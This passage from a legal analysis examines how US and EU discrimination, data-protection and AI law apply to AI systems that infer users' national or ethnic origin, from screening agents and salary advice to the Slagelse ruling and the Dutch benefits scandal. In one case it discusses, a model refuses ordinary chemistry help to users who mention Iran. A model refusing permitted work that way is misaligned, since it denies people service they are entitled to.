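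Sanctions mostly depend on where someone is. The sanctions on Iran restrict services to people in the country and to its government, with exceptions for some internet communication tools. An American citizen visiting Tehran may therefore lose access to a service that an Iranian citizen in Ohio can keep using. In 2012, an Apple Store employee in Georgia confused nationality with location and refused to sell an iPad to a young American citizen after hearing her speak Farsi. A model that refuses users who mention Iran may be making the same mistake.

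AI companies also exclude customers by choice. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would not serve companies more than half owned by companies from regions it doesn't support, such as China. Little in federal antidiscrimination law addresses a business customer's ownership, and a Chinese engineer at an American company can still use the product. But terms that excluded Chinese citizens as individuals would violate California's Unruh Act unless federal law required them, and after *White v. Square*, a Chinese citizen could sue without opening an account.

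### The five cases under US law

The screening case is the clearest violation. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act cover decisions by an employer or landlord whose agent gives applicants lower scores because of their national origin, even if the scores are accurate. The main uncertainty is whether there is intent when nobody knew what the model was doing. After *Mobley*, an applicant may also be able to sue the company that supplied the agent.

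The salary case depends on who uses the figure. If an employer uses the model to set a Nigerian engineer's pay and the figure is lower because of the engineer's origin, that is disparate treatment. If a chatbot gives the engineer the same figure as advice, Title VII doesn't apply, although the advice could cost the engineer as much. The engineer could try Section 1981 by arguing that the chatbot reacted to ancestry, or the Unruh Act if the engineer lives in California, but would have to prove intent under both. Tonneau and colleagues found that models respond inconsistently to different cues, which would make intent harder to prove.

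In the refusal case, the law depends first on where the user is. If she is in Iran, the company may have to refuse her any service. If she is in Ohio, sanctions don't require a refusal. Export controls don't require one either if the answer is in any published chemistry textbook, because those controls don't cover published information. But no federal law clearly forbids the refusal. In California, she would have a strong claim if the company had instructed the model to be careful with Iranians, but a weak one if the model had learned to do so in training.

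The values case is almost entirely outside US law. Advice about aging parents does not count as employment, housing or credit, even when the question involves a job offer. The Unruh Act protects primary language, but a Californian who writes in Arabic would have to show that advice leaning toward family duty is worse service, not just different, and that the company intended the difference. A developer's free-speech defense would also be strongest here, because the complaint would be about the opinions in the reply.

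The format case raises no serious legal problem. Guessing from a user's location that they use rupees doesn't involve a protected trait, and guessing it from an Indian name would do almost no harm. Either guess would become a legal matter only if the currency affected what the user paid.

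## Nationality and ethnic origin in EU equality law

EU law has separate rules for nationality and ethnic origin. The nationality rules mainly stop governments, employers and sellers from treating citizens of one member state worse than citizens of another. The ethnic origin rules protect everybody, including people from outside the EU, but they don't cover differences in treatment based on nationality. For example, a company breaks EU law if its AI agent turns down a Nigerian applicant because she is Igbo, but it may not be breaking EU law if the reason is her Nigerian citizenship.

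### The two sets of rules

Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids discrimination based on nationality wherever EU law applies. A 1989 case concerned Ian Cowan, a British tourist seriously injured in an attack in the Paris metro. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) recounts that he had the same right to compensation from the French state as a French citizen. It adds that a rule based on country of residence can indirectly discriminate by nationality.

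More specific rules cover jobs and sales. Under the law on free movement of workers, an employer in Germany can't pay a Romanian less than a German because of nationality. Since *Angonese* (2000), this rule has bound private employers as well as governments. The Services Directive of 2006 bars businesses from setting terms that discriminate by a customer's nationality or residence, unless objective reasons, such as delivery costs, justify the difference.

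The Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 goes further for many cross-border purchases, including online services such as cloud storage and probably chatbot subscriptions. A chatbot company could charge €10 a month on its Bulgarian site and €20 on its Danish one, but it would have to let a customer in Denmark buy on the Bulgarian site at the Bulgarian price. It couldn't charge a customer more because it guessed from her name that she is Danish.

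The Race Equality Directive (Directive 2000/43) covers ethnic origin. A directive sets results that member states must achieve through their own laws, so a victim usually sues under a national law based on it.

| Rule | Ground | Whom it protects | Main areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | Nationality | EU citizens | Situations that EU law governs |
| Free movement of workers | Nationality | EU citizens working in another member state | Hiring, pay, working conditions |
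| Services Directive | Nationality, residence | Mainly EU citizens | Most commercial services |
| Geo-blocking Regulation | Nationality, residence | EU citizens and people living in the EU | Cross-border purchases |
| Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Everyone | Jobs, education, health care, social protection, goods and services, housing |

Directive 2000/43 covers any service available to the public, which should include a general chatbot, whereas the American law on public accommodations lists physical places. In its 2025 ruling on Danish housing, the Court of Justice held that renting out homes for payment is a service even if the landlord is a nonprofit and charges below-market rent. A paid chatbot plan easily meets that test. A free one that earns money from advertising probably does too, because the Court has held in other cases that the payment doesn't have to come from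 the user.

### Third-country nationals

The two sets of rules leave a gap for third-country nationals, who are not citizens of any member state. The Court has read Article 18 as applying only to EU citizens. Directive 2000/43 protects third-country nationals from ethnic discrimination, but it doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality or their legal status as foreigners.

In *Kamberaj* (2012), the authorities in Bolzano, Italy, refused a housing benefit to an Albanian citizen who was a long-term resident. As a presentation by Birkelund explains, they treated him differently because he was a third-country national, not because of his ethnic origin. Directive 2000/43 therefore didn't help him. The Court let him rely on a directive that gives many third-country nationals equal treatment in jobs, social assistance and housing after five years of legal residence. Another directive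 entitles most third-country nationals with work permits to equal pay and working conditions.

These directives fill only part of the gap. Neither applies in Denmark or Ireland, and neither helps a newcomer whom an employer refuses to hire. Suppose a housing company in Berlin tells its AI agent to reject everyone who isn't an EU citizen. The agent would not reject Maral, who has a French passport, but it would reject a Nigerian who arrived last year, and no EU rule on nationality would clearly help him. He would have to show that the company was really excluding people by ethnic origin, or that its rule put certain ethnic groups at a disadvantage the company couldn't justify.

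### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under Directive 2000/43, direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favorably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation." The other person, called the comparator, can be hypothetical because the definition includes "would be," so a court may ask how an employer would have treated the same applicant with a different origin. A counterfactual audit of an AI system makes much the same comparison.

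An employer or seller can't justify direct discrimination, even with a good business reason, unless it is positive action or the job genuinely requires a certain origin.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the rule isn't justified. For example, a screening agent may reject every degree from outside the EU. The employer then has to show that the rule helps to achieve a legitimate aim, that nothing less harmful would work as well, and that the harm isn't out of proportion to the benefit. This doctrine resembles disparate impact in US law, but European governments and courts aren't abandoning it.

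Most disputes are about which of the two definitions applies, because that determines whether an employer or seller may offer a justification.

### Immigrants, electricity meters and a car loan

*Feryn* (2008) concerned a Belgian company that installed garage doors. Its director said publicly that he was looking for fitters but couldn't hire immigrants. According to a presentation by Rosenberg Khwaja, his reason was that customers were reluctant to let immigrants into their homes. The Court held that such a statement is direct discrimination even if no rejected applicant comes forward. The company could escape liability only by showing that it didn't hire the way its director said it did. Its customers' prejudice gave it a financial reason to discriminate, as Becker described, but that reason was not a defense.

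In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters at a height of six to seven meters in districts where most residents were Roma, and below two meters elsewhere. It said that people in those districts tampered with the meters. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of the districts, couldn't read her meter. She wasn't Roma, but the Court held that the directive protects anyone who suffers because of ethnic origin, even if it isn't their own. *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (Math, 2026) stresses that the Court also found the placement of the meters offensive, because it suggested that Roma as a whole were potential thieves.

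The company was using statistical discrimination. It couldn't tell who would tamper with a meter, so it judged everyone by the district. In other disputes it had said that Roma did most of the tampering. The Court treated this claim as possible evidence that the policy rested on ethnic stereotypes rather than as a defense, especially since the company had offered no figures and called the problem common knowledge. If the Bulgarian court found that the residents' ethnic origin was a reason for introducing or keeping the high meters, the policy would be direct discrimination.

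The Court then took a much narrower approach in *Jyske Finans* (2017). Ismar Huskic, who was born in Bosnia and had been a Danish citizen since 2000, applied with his partner for a car loan. Both sent copies of their Danish driving licenses, which state the holder's place of birth. The lender also asked him for a passport or residence permit because he was born outside the EU and its close European partners, but it didn't ask his partner, who was born in Denmark.

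The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Nobody can infer Huskic's ethnic origin from his birthplace alone, since ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors and a country can have more than one ethnic group. The Court also rejected the argument that the lender's rule indirectly discriminated by favoring ethnic Danes. The rule affected everyone born outside the listed countries, and the Court required a specific comparison showing harm to a particular ethnic group.

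Under this reasoning, a lender fares better with a broad rule. Extra checks for one Bosnian minority would be plainly illegal, but extra checks covering most of the world would harm no "particular" group. Farkas asks in a presentation whether the Court discarded something worth keeping along with what it meant to reject.

Two later rulings took the same approach, according to Math. In one, from 2021, the Court held that Directive 2000/43 did not cover an Austrian rule requiring third-country nationals to prove language skills to get housing assistance.

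### Denmark's "non-Western" criterion

In *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (usually called *Slagelse*), decided on December 18, 2025, the Grand Chamber, a 15-judge panel for important cases, partly departed from the Court's earlier approach.

Danish law applies special rules to public housing estates that have at least two of four problems (unemployment, crime, little education and low incomes) and where more than half of the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants." If an estate meets these conditions for five years, its owner must plan to cut public family housing there to 40% of all homes by 2030. The owner may sell or demolish buildings, which can mean evicting tenants. An estate with all four problems doesn't need such a plan if 49% of its residents belong to that group.

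Eleven of the tenants in the case lived in Mjølnerparken, a Copenhagen estate. All eleven were Danish citizens, and nine had lived there for more than 20 years. Maral is a citizen of a country that Denmark considers Western, but if she moved to Copenhagen, she would probably count as a non-Western immigrant too, because she was born in Beirut.

The Court repeated that neither nationality nor country of birth alone is enough to establish ethnic origin. But the Danish criterion combines a person's birthplace, the parents' birthplaces and citizenships, and a list of countries that count as Western. The Court held that such a combination can amount to a distinction by ethnic origin. A judge may also consider what politicians wrote when they proposed the law, and in this case they referred to residents' ethnic origin.

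According to Math, a lawyer who has worked with groups supporting the tenants, the Danish government objected that the non-Western category covers 88% of the world's population, who do not share an ethnicity. The Court answered that a criterion can be ethnic even if it covers many origins. Otherwise the directive would not protect people when somebody discriminated against several groups at once. The Court applied the same reasoning to indirect discrimination, which removes one of the main obstacles that *Jyske Finans* had created.

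To decide whether the law treated tenants less favorably, the Court compared them with tenants on estates that had similar social problems but fewer non-Western residents. Only the first group faced an increased risk of losing their homes, and the Court held that this risk can itself be less favorable treatment. It didn't matter that the owners chose whom to evict by income and criminal record, or that they also evicted some ethnic Danes.

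The Court left the final decision to the Danish judges. If they find signs of direct discrimination, the government has to prove that residents' ethnic origin played no part in the law. If they find only indirect discrimination, the government can try to justify it. But the Court said the aim of integrating third-country nationals can't justify applying the law to EU citizens, including Danes.

### Critics of the ruling

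The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, had proposed a simpler test. As Greco explains in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU*, Ćapeta considers that ethnic origin can be a matter of perception. On her view, a law that divides people into "us" and "them" draws an ethnic distinction even if "they" have nothing in common, so it doesn't matter how many factors a criterion combines.

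de Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, think the Court left a significant loophole by continuing to require several factors. In practice, a single feature such as a surname or skin colour can be why someone is treated worse. A government that wants to exclude a minority could pick one formally neutral criterion, such as country of birth, and argue that it has nothing to do with ethnicity. López Zurita (2026), in *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, is more hopeful and describes the ruling as a departure from *Jyske Finans*, though also as a missed opportunity to define ethnic origin.

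De Vries and Ganty seem right about current law, because the Court quoted the single-criterion rule from *Jyske Finans* with approval. A lender could still ask only people born outside Europe for their passports. But the lender would now find this practice harder to defend if someone produced internal emails about keeping out Muslims or Arabs, since the Court has made clear that context matters.

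Integration is also disputed. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) warns that the Court has let governments use housing policy to control minorities as long as the measures are proportionate and target only third-country nationals. If so, the gap in the nationality rules would reappear in the rules on ethnic origin, because governments could justify such measures against foreigners but not against citizens.

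Danish judges have already shown how much discretion they have. On November 23, 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court found no direct discrimination in the evictions of tenants from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, the newspaper B.T. reported in *Højesteret* (2026). The estate was not part of the *Slagelse* case. Almen Modstand, a group that campaigns against the law, called the judgment incomprehensible, according to Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*.

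The single-criterion rule also complicates audits of AI systems. If an auditor changes only "born in Denmark" to "born in Bosnia" and an agent scores the applicant lower, a company could cite *Jyske Finans* and argue that the agent reacted to birthplace, not ethnic origin. An audit for a European court should therefore also change the name, languages and schools along with the birthplace, to show how the agent treats an applicant most people would take to be Bosnian.

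### Accurate averages

EU law saw a dispute similar to the one over women's pensions in *Manhart*. A 2004 directive on sex equality forbade insurers to charge men and women different premiums, but let member states keep such differences if accurate statistics supported them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court struck it down with effect from December 21, 2012.

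The Court ruled on the narrow ground that the directive aimed at equal premiums and that an exception with no end date contradicted this aim. It didn't say that using accurate averages is always unacceptable. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had gone further, arguing that insurers use sex as a convenient substitute for habits and living conditions that are harder to measure. Her example of a practice nobody would accept was a health insurer that set premiums by skin color because the risk of skin cancer varies with it.

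The Court came closer to Kokott's position in *X* (2014). Finland had calculated lump-sum payments for workplace injuries from the average life expectancies of men and women, so an injured man got less than a woman of the same age with the same injury. The Court rejected this method, partly because such a generalization can be wrong for an individual man.

The answer is clearer for ethnic origin, because Directive 2000/43 has never had an exception for statistics. If an employer's agent offers Igbo engineers less because they accept less on average, the employer can't defend itself by proving the average correct. Accuracy can help in a case of indirect discrimination. An employer that rejects certain foreign degrees would have to show both that those degrees predict worse performance and that a skills test wouldn't work as well.

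Proxies fall between these cases. In its guidelines on *Test-Achats*, the European Commission said that car insurers may charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, because engine size itself affects risk. They may not set premiums by a driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve to guess the driver's sex. By analogy, an agent could consider whether an applicant speaks German well enough for a job, but not whether the applicant speaks Igbo at home.

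### When an algorithm discriminates directly

An employer can be liable for direct discrimination without intending it. The Court held in *Dekker* (1990), a case about a pregnant job applicant, that liability does not depend on fault. An employer that never tested its screening agent therefore can't use its ignorance as a defense, though it might be able to in the United States.

The employer could still argue that it had no ethnic reason for its decision, since *CHEZ* requires a reason "relating to" ethnic origin and nobody chose the pattern the model learned. But *CHEZ* covers maintaining a practice for such a reason as well as introducing one. If the employer keeps using the agent after an audit shows that it marks down Igbo names, a court could find that ethnic origin helps determine the results and that the employer has accepted this.

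Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to classify biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. They describe two ways an algorithm can discriminate directly.

An algorithm can use a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council let people of pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Peter James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the rule referred only to pension age and the council meant well. Similarly, an experimental hiring program at Amazon could discriminate by sex without data on applicants' sex, because it marked down résumés from graduates of two women's colleges.

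An algorithm can also reproduce the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from. If managers rated Roma employees lower out of bias and a program learned to predict those ratings, ethnic origin would influence the program's scores through the managers' bias. British courts treat unconscious bias in a person as direct discrimination. Adams-Prassl and colleagues see no reason to treat such bias more leniently when an employer automates it.

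The more common view, which Philipp Hacker defended in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is that most proxies lead to indirect discrimination. A program that uses postcodes or work history applies the same criteria to everyone, and few of these criteria match a protected group exactly. If every correlated criterion counted as direct discrimination, employers could not justify even useful ones. On Hacker's view, an employer can defend a proxy partly by showing that it predicts well, so the model's accuracy is central to the case.

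The Court hasn't decided which of these views applies to algorithms. In *Hay* (2013), it found direct discrimination against a gay employee whose employer gave a bonus only to employees who married, at a time when same-sex couples couldn't marry in France. Unmarried heterosexual employees didn't get the bonus either, so a criterion doesn't have to match the protected trait perfectly to discriminate directly. But *Jyske Finans* shows that even birthplace may not be close enough to ethnic origin.

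Whether a criterion is neutral probably depends on the type of system. A credit model that gives some weight to postcodes fits Hacker's description well. A language model that processes a whole application, including the applicant's name, languages and school in Lagos, is closer to *Slagelse*, because it combines the kinds of facts from which a person would infer ethnic origin. If its score changes because of that combination, it is hard to call the criterion neutral.

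### Proof and risk

Job applicants rarely know how an algorithm scored the others, but under Directive 2000/43 they have to establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to prove there was none. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer whom a German company rejected twice without an interview, asked to see the file of the person it had hired. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that she had no right to see it, but that a court could count the company's refusal to share any information against it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the American court let the company keep its bias tests confidential. A European court could also allow a company to withhold such tests and still treat its refusal to disclose them as a reason to shift the burden of proof.

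*Slagelse* may help applicants even more. In the earlier example, an American plaintiff would probably lose if she could show only that an agent rejected 40% of applications under Nigerian names and 30% under Canadian ones. If an increased risk is itself less favorable treatment, a European plaintiff could rely on that difference without showing that her name caused her own rejection. The Court was discussing a housing law that affected whole estates, so judges might not apply this reasoning to a single job application. She might also still have to prove her own loss to get full compensation.

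### Replies as discrimination

In *Generative Discrimination* (2024), Hacker, Brent Mittelstadt, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Sandra Wachter examine systems that produce text and images. They distinguish openly demeaning content from biases that appear only across many outputs, such as when an image generator mostly draws white men when asked for people in important jobs. They argue that both the companies that build these systems and those that deploy them should be liable for discriminatory output, but that existing law handles the subtler biases poorly, since no single image is discriminatory on its own.

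Demeaning replies may count as harassment, which Directive 2000/43 treats as a form of discrimination. Harassment means unwanted conduct related to ethnic origin that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and creating a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. The victim doesn't have to show that someone else was treated better. Some of the mocking replies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues got from Claude 3 Opus might qualify if the user's origin prompted them. One condescending answer about fishing and folk music probably doesn't create a hostile environment, but a tutor or workplace assistant that talked to someone that way every day could.

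A company would find it hard to argue that the content of its chatbot's answers isn't part of the service. In *CHEZ*, the Court treated an electricity meter as part of the supply of electricity, and answers are what chatbot users pay for. Directive 2000/43 also has no exemption for media content, unlike the 2004 directive on sex equality.

### The five cases under EU law

The screening case is again the clearest violation. Directive 2000/43 covers jobs and housing, and an agent that gives lower scores for a combination of name, schools and languages is probably discriminating directly, even if nobody intended it. An agent that rejects French applicants in Germany for being French breaks the nationality rules. One that rejects only people without EU citizenship may break neither set of rules, unless citizenship is a pretext for excluding people by ethnic origin or the policy puts some ethnic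 groups at a disadvantage that the employer can't justify.

In the salary case, an employer that uses the lower figure to set pay is in the same position. Unlike under US law, the chatbot's advice may also be illegal, because the directive covers services. The user would have to show that the model treated her name as a sign of ethnic origin. A name such as Chukwuemeka indicates language, family tradition and ethnic group at once, which a passport does not, so it is more than a single criterion like a birthplace.

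The refusal case is harder. "From Iran" could describe a citizenship, which the directive excludes, or a birthplace, which isn't enough after *Jyske Finans*. If the user also writes in Kurdish or mentions her religion, she has a better argument. If she lives in the EU, she could try the Geo-blocking Regulation, which covers customers by residence as well as citizenship. But it regulates the terms on which a company offers its service, and those terms don't obviously include behavior a model learned in training.

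In the values case, the system responds to Arabic, which people of many ethnic origins speak. Since *Slagelse*, that variety is no longer an obstacle, but language is still only one factor, so indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. The user would have to show that advice leaning toward family duty puts Arabic speakers at a disadvantage. This would be easier to show if the model left out the option of taking the job than if it only said more about her parents. The company could try to justify the difference by its aim of giving useful advice, but it would have to explain why it didn't just ask her what she wanted.

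Adapting formats is lawful, since showing prices in rupees to someone in India harms nobody. Within the EU, a chatbot could likewise show prices in kroner to a customer in Copenhagen, as long as it didn't also redirect her to the more expensive Danish site without asking. EU data protection law separately governs whether a company may guess a user's origin.

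## Inferring a person's origin under EU data and AI law

A company can break EU law by guessing where someone comes from, even if it never treats them worse because of the guess. Equality law mainly concerns unequal treatment, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, to any processing of personal data. Processing means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable person, including drawing conclusions from it. The GDPR protects people in the EU regardless of citizenship, including third-country nationals, and also binds foreign companies that offer services there.

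### Data that reveal ethnic origin

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a contract, and it may use only the data its purpose requires. Article 9 adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, which forbids processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin," along with data on religion, health and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. Article 9 does not list nationality. If a chatbot's memory records that Maral is a French citizen, only the ordinary rules apply, but Article 9 applies too if it records that her family is Armenian.

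Article 9 also covers sensitive facts that can be deduced from other data. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests and published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. One director failed to file a declaration and challenged the penalty. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the director's sexual orientation from it.

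The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, reads the ruling as covering any information that may reveal racial or ethnic origin. The wording of Article 9 supports that reading, because it refers to data "concerning" sexual orientation but data "revealing" ethnic origin, and "revealing" fits indirect clues more naturally.

The Court later went further in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), holding that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines on Amazon as health data about the customer, although the customer might have been buying them for someone else. A chatbot that wrongly records Maral as an Arab is therefore probably still processing sensitive data about her.

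None of these cases concerned ethnic origin, which the GDPR doesn't define. If the Court borrowed its definition from *Jyske Finans*, a birthplace alone would not reveal ethnic origin. But that case was about whether a lender's rule distinguished people by ethnic origin, while Article 9 depends on what someone could learn from the data. A reader would learn a lot about ethnic origin from Maral's birthplace, surname and first language together, and a chatbot's memory may well contain all three.

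### Names, languages, IP addresses and hidden guesses

Names are the hardest ordinary cue to classify. Many Nigerians can tell that a man named "Chukwuemeka" is Igbo about as clearly as people can tell someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. But if names were always sensitive data, nearly every business would need explicit consent or another exception to keep a customer list. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies the same wording, avoids this result by treating names as sensitive only when an organization uses them because they indicate ethnicity or religion.

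That compromise is hard to reconcile with the *Meta* ruling, in which the company's aim made no difference, but it is the only workable rule anyone has proposed for customer lists. Under it, a chatbot could put a user's name at the bottom of a cover letter without triggering Article 9. It would need an exception under that article if it inferred the user's ethnic origin from the name and chose recipes accordingly, as the models Pawar and colleagues tested seemed to do.

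A language setting usually reveals less about a person's origin than a surname does. People of many ethnic origins use Arabic, and Maral writes in English. But Igbo or Romani can be as informative as a surname. Showing menus in the language a user picked doesn't require guessing their origin. In the values case, Article 9 could apply only if the chatbot takes Arabic as a sign of the user's ethnic background and adjusts its advice to match.

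An IP address can be personal data, as the Court held in *Breyer* (2016), but it shows only roughly where a device is. A company that switches to rupees for an IP address in India learns nothing about the user's ethnic origin, so the ordinary rules for personal data are enough. A more precise location might reveal ethnic origin with some probability if it placed someone in a district where nearly everyone is Roma, like the one in *CHEZ*.

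The fourth cue is a guess about the user that a language model can encode in the long lists of numbers it computes from a prompt. No employee reads this guess, and it may never appear in the reply. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's guesses about race predicted its salary advice, which suggests that such guesses can matter.

There is a good argument that Article 9 covers a model's guesses about a person's ethnic origin even when the model doesn't write them down. The prompt is personal data if the company can link it to a user, running the model on it is processing, and the company's aim is irrelevant. If the hidden guess lowers a salary figure, the model has used the person's ethnic origin. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 9 by never having the model write down its guesses.

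The opposing argument is that numbers nobody has decoded don't reveal anything. They may last only seconds, and they may mix ethnic origin with education, dialect and topic. A strict reading of the law would also make it almost impossible to offer a language model in the EU, because any model trained on human writing picks up associations between words and groups.

The Court faced a similar problem with search engines, which index pages that contain sensitive data without looking for it. In *GC and Others* (2019), it held that the ban applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's responsibilities and powers, and through a check after someone asks it to remove a link. A court could treat developers the same way. They would not have to prevent every hidden inference in advance, but would have to act once a user or an audit showed that the model's behavior depended on inferred ethnic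 origin. That seems a better rule than either extreme, though it would give little protection to users who never learn of the inference.

### Consent and users' own statements

Explicit consent is the most useful exception for a chatbot company. The user must expressly agree to a specific use and be free to refuse. A setting that lets the chatbot tailor replies to the background a user describes could meet this test, but a sentence deep in the terms of service would not. Consent is a weak basis for an employer's screening agent, because few job applicants feel free to refuse.

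A user who tells a chatbot something has not consented to every use of it. Suppose Maral mentions that she is Armenian when she asks for an Easter recipe. She plainly wants the chatbot to use that fact in the recipe, although a cautious company would still ask for her express consent before processing it. If the company stores the fact and the chatbot uses it a month later, when she asks about a salary, they are using it for a purpose she never agreed to.

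Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In the *Meta* case, the Court limited this exception to users who had deliberately chosen to make the information accessible to the general public, which someone typing into a private chat has not done. A user who pastes in another person's CV can't consent on that person's behalf.

A company can use a statement such as "I'm a French citizen" to answer a question about consulates because its contract with the user requires it to, and Article 9 doesn't apply.

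### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Although Article 9 leaves out nationality, the best-known penalty for using origin as a risk signal, against the Dutch tax office, concerned nationality. The office pays parents an allowance toward childcare and checks applications for fraud. For years it kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which do not affect a Dutch citizen's right to the allowance. It also ran an automated system that scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Officials also used nationality to search for organized fraud.

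The tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay tens of thousands of euros. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in July 2020. The tax office should have deleted the second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still had them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority called the practice unlawful and discriminatory. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the authority found that the tax office did not need the data to assess applications, fight organized fraud or score risk.

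The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Its internal policy normally limited fines to €1 million per breach, but it considered this case serious enough to set the policy aside, according to Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

The decision relies on Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR, which require a legal basis for all processing, so the authority could fine the minister without showing that nationality reveals ethnic origin. The authority asked whether the tax office needed nationality for its task. A foreign parent's right to the allowance can depend on lawful residence, for example, but an official can check residence status directly. An economist would instead ask whether nationality improved fraud predictions. It might have improved them slightly and still have been unnecessary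 for the task.

Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that in April 2022, the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people whom the office suspected of fraud, often wrongly. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* adds that the office had told staff to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

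### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it.

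Companies often respond that a person made the final decision. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had decided. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the decision, because the agency calculated the score and the bank refused the loan.

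The same reasoning applies to a vendor whose software scores job applicants, if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score. It applies less clearly to the Dutch risk system, which selected applications for officials to examine. The score was effectively the decision if officials stopped payments to almost everyone the system selected, but if they checked each application properly, the score determined only who faced a check.

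Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data. A company can't base an automated decision on ethnic origin just because the decision is necessary for a contract. It needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Few employers could meet those conditions for an agent that gives people with Igbo names lower scores. A chatbot's salary advice probably isn't a decision under Article 22, because the user can ignore it.

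People can also demand an explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and suggested that it could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual audit of her case, and if the system had used her name or birthplace, it might give her the evidence she needed for a discrimination claim.

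### The AI Act and its new dates

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their race, religion or certain other traits. The ban would cover a voice assistant that guessed users' race from their speech, but not a chatbot that guessed it from a typed name, because a name is not biometric data.

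The EU AI Act's ban on biometric categorization lists race but not ethnic origin or nationality. A system that infers Moroccan origin from an accent might therefore fall outside the ban, but the act treats biometric categorization by other sensitive or protected traits as high-risk.

High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. These uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers, the act's term for developers, must examine their training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell workers and applicants that the system is being used. Private landlords' screening of tenants isn't on the high-risk list unless it amounts to a credit check, so an agent that is high-risk when it ranks job applicants may not be when it ranks tenants.

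Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8 and in force since July 27, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard had appeared.

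| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race and certain other traits from biometric data | February 2, 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | July 27, 2026 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

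The delay may last longer for systems already in use. If a hiring tool is on the market before December 2, 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. That exemption may matter less for language models, which companies replace often, than for older scoring software. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A benefits office that runs a risk system like the Dutch one could therefore have more than three years left to comply with the AI Act, though the GDPR already applies to it.

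### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company that wants to know whether its AI system treats ethnic groups differently may need the data that Article 9 restricts. A counterfactual audit with invented applicants avoids this problem because it uses no real person's data, but it doesn't show what happened to real applicants, who differ in more than their names. Kearney and colleagues could test models on real conversations only because the participants had reported their ethnicity.

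Suppose an employer in Berlin wants to check whether its AI agent rejects Igbo applicants more often than others with similar qualifications. To do this, it needs data on applicants' ethnic origin. It can ask them, but many won't answer, and some will suspect that the answer affects their chances. It can guess from their names, but some guesses will be wrong, and it will be creating sensitive data about people who never supplied it.

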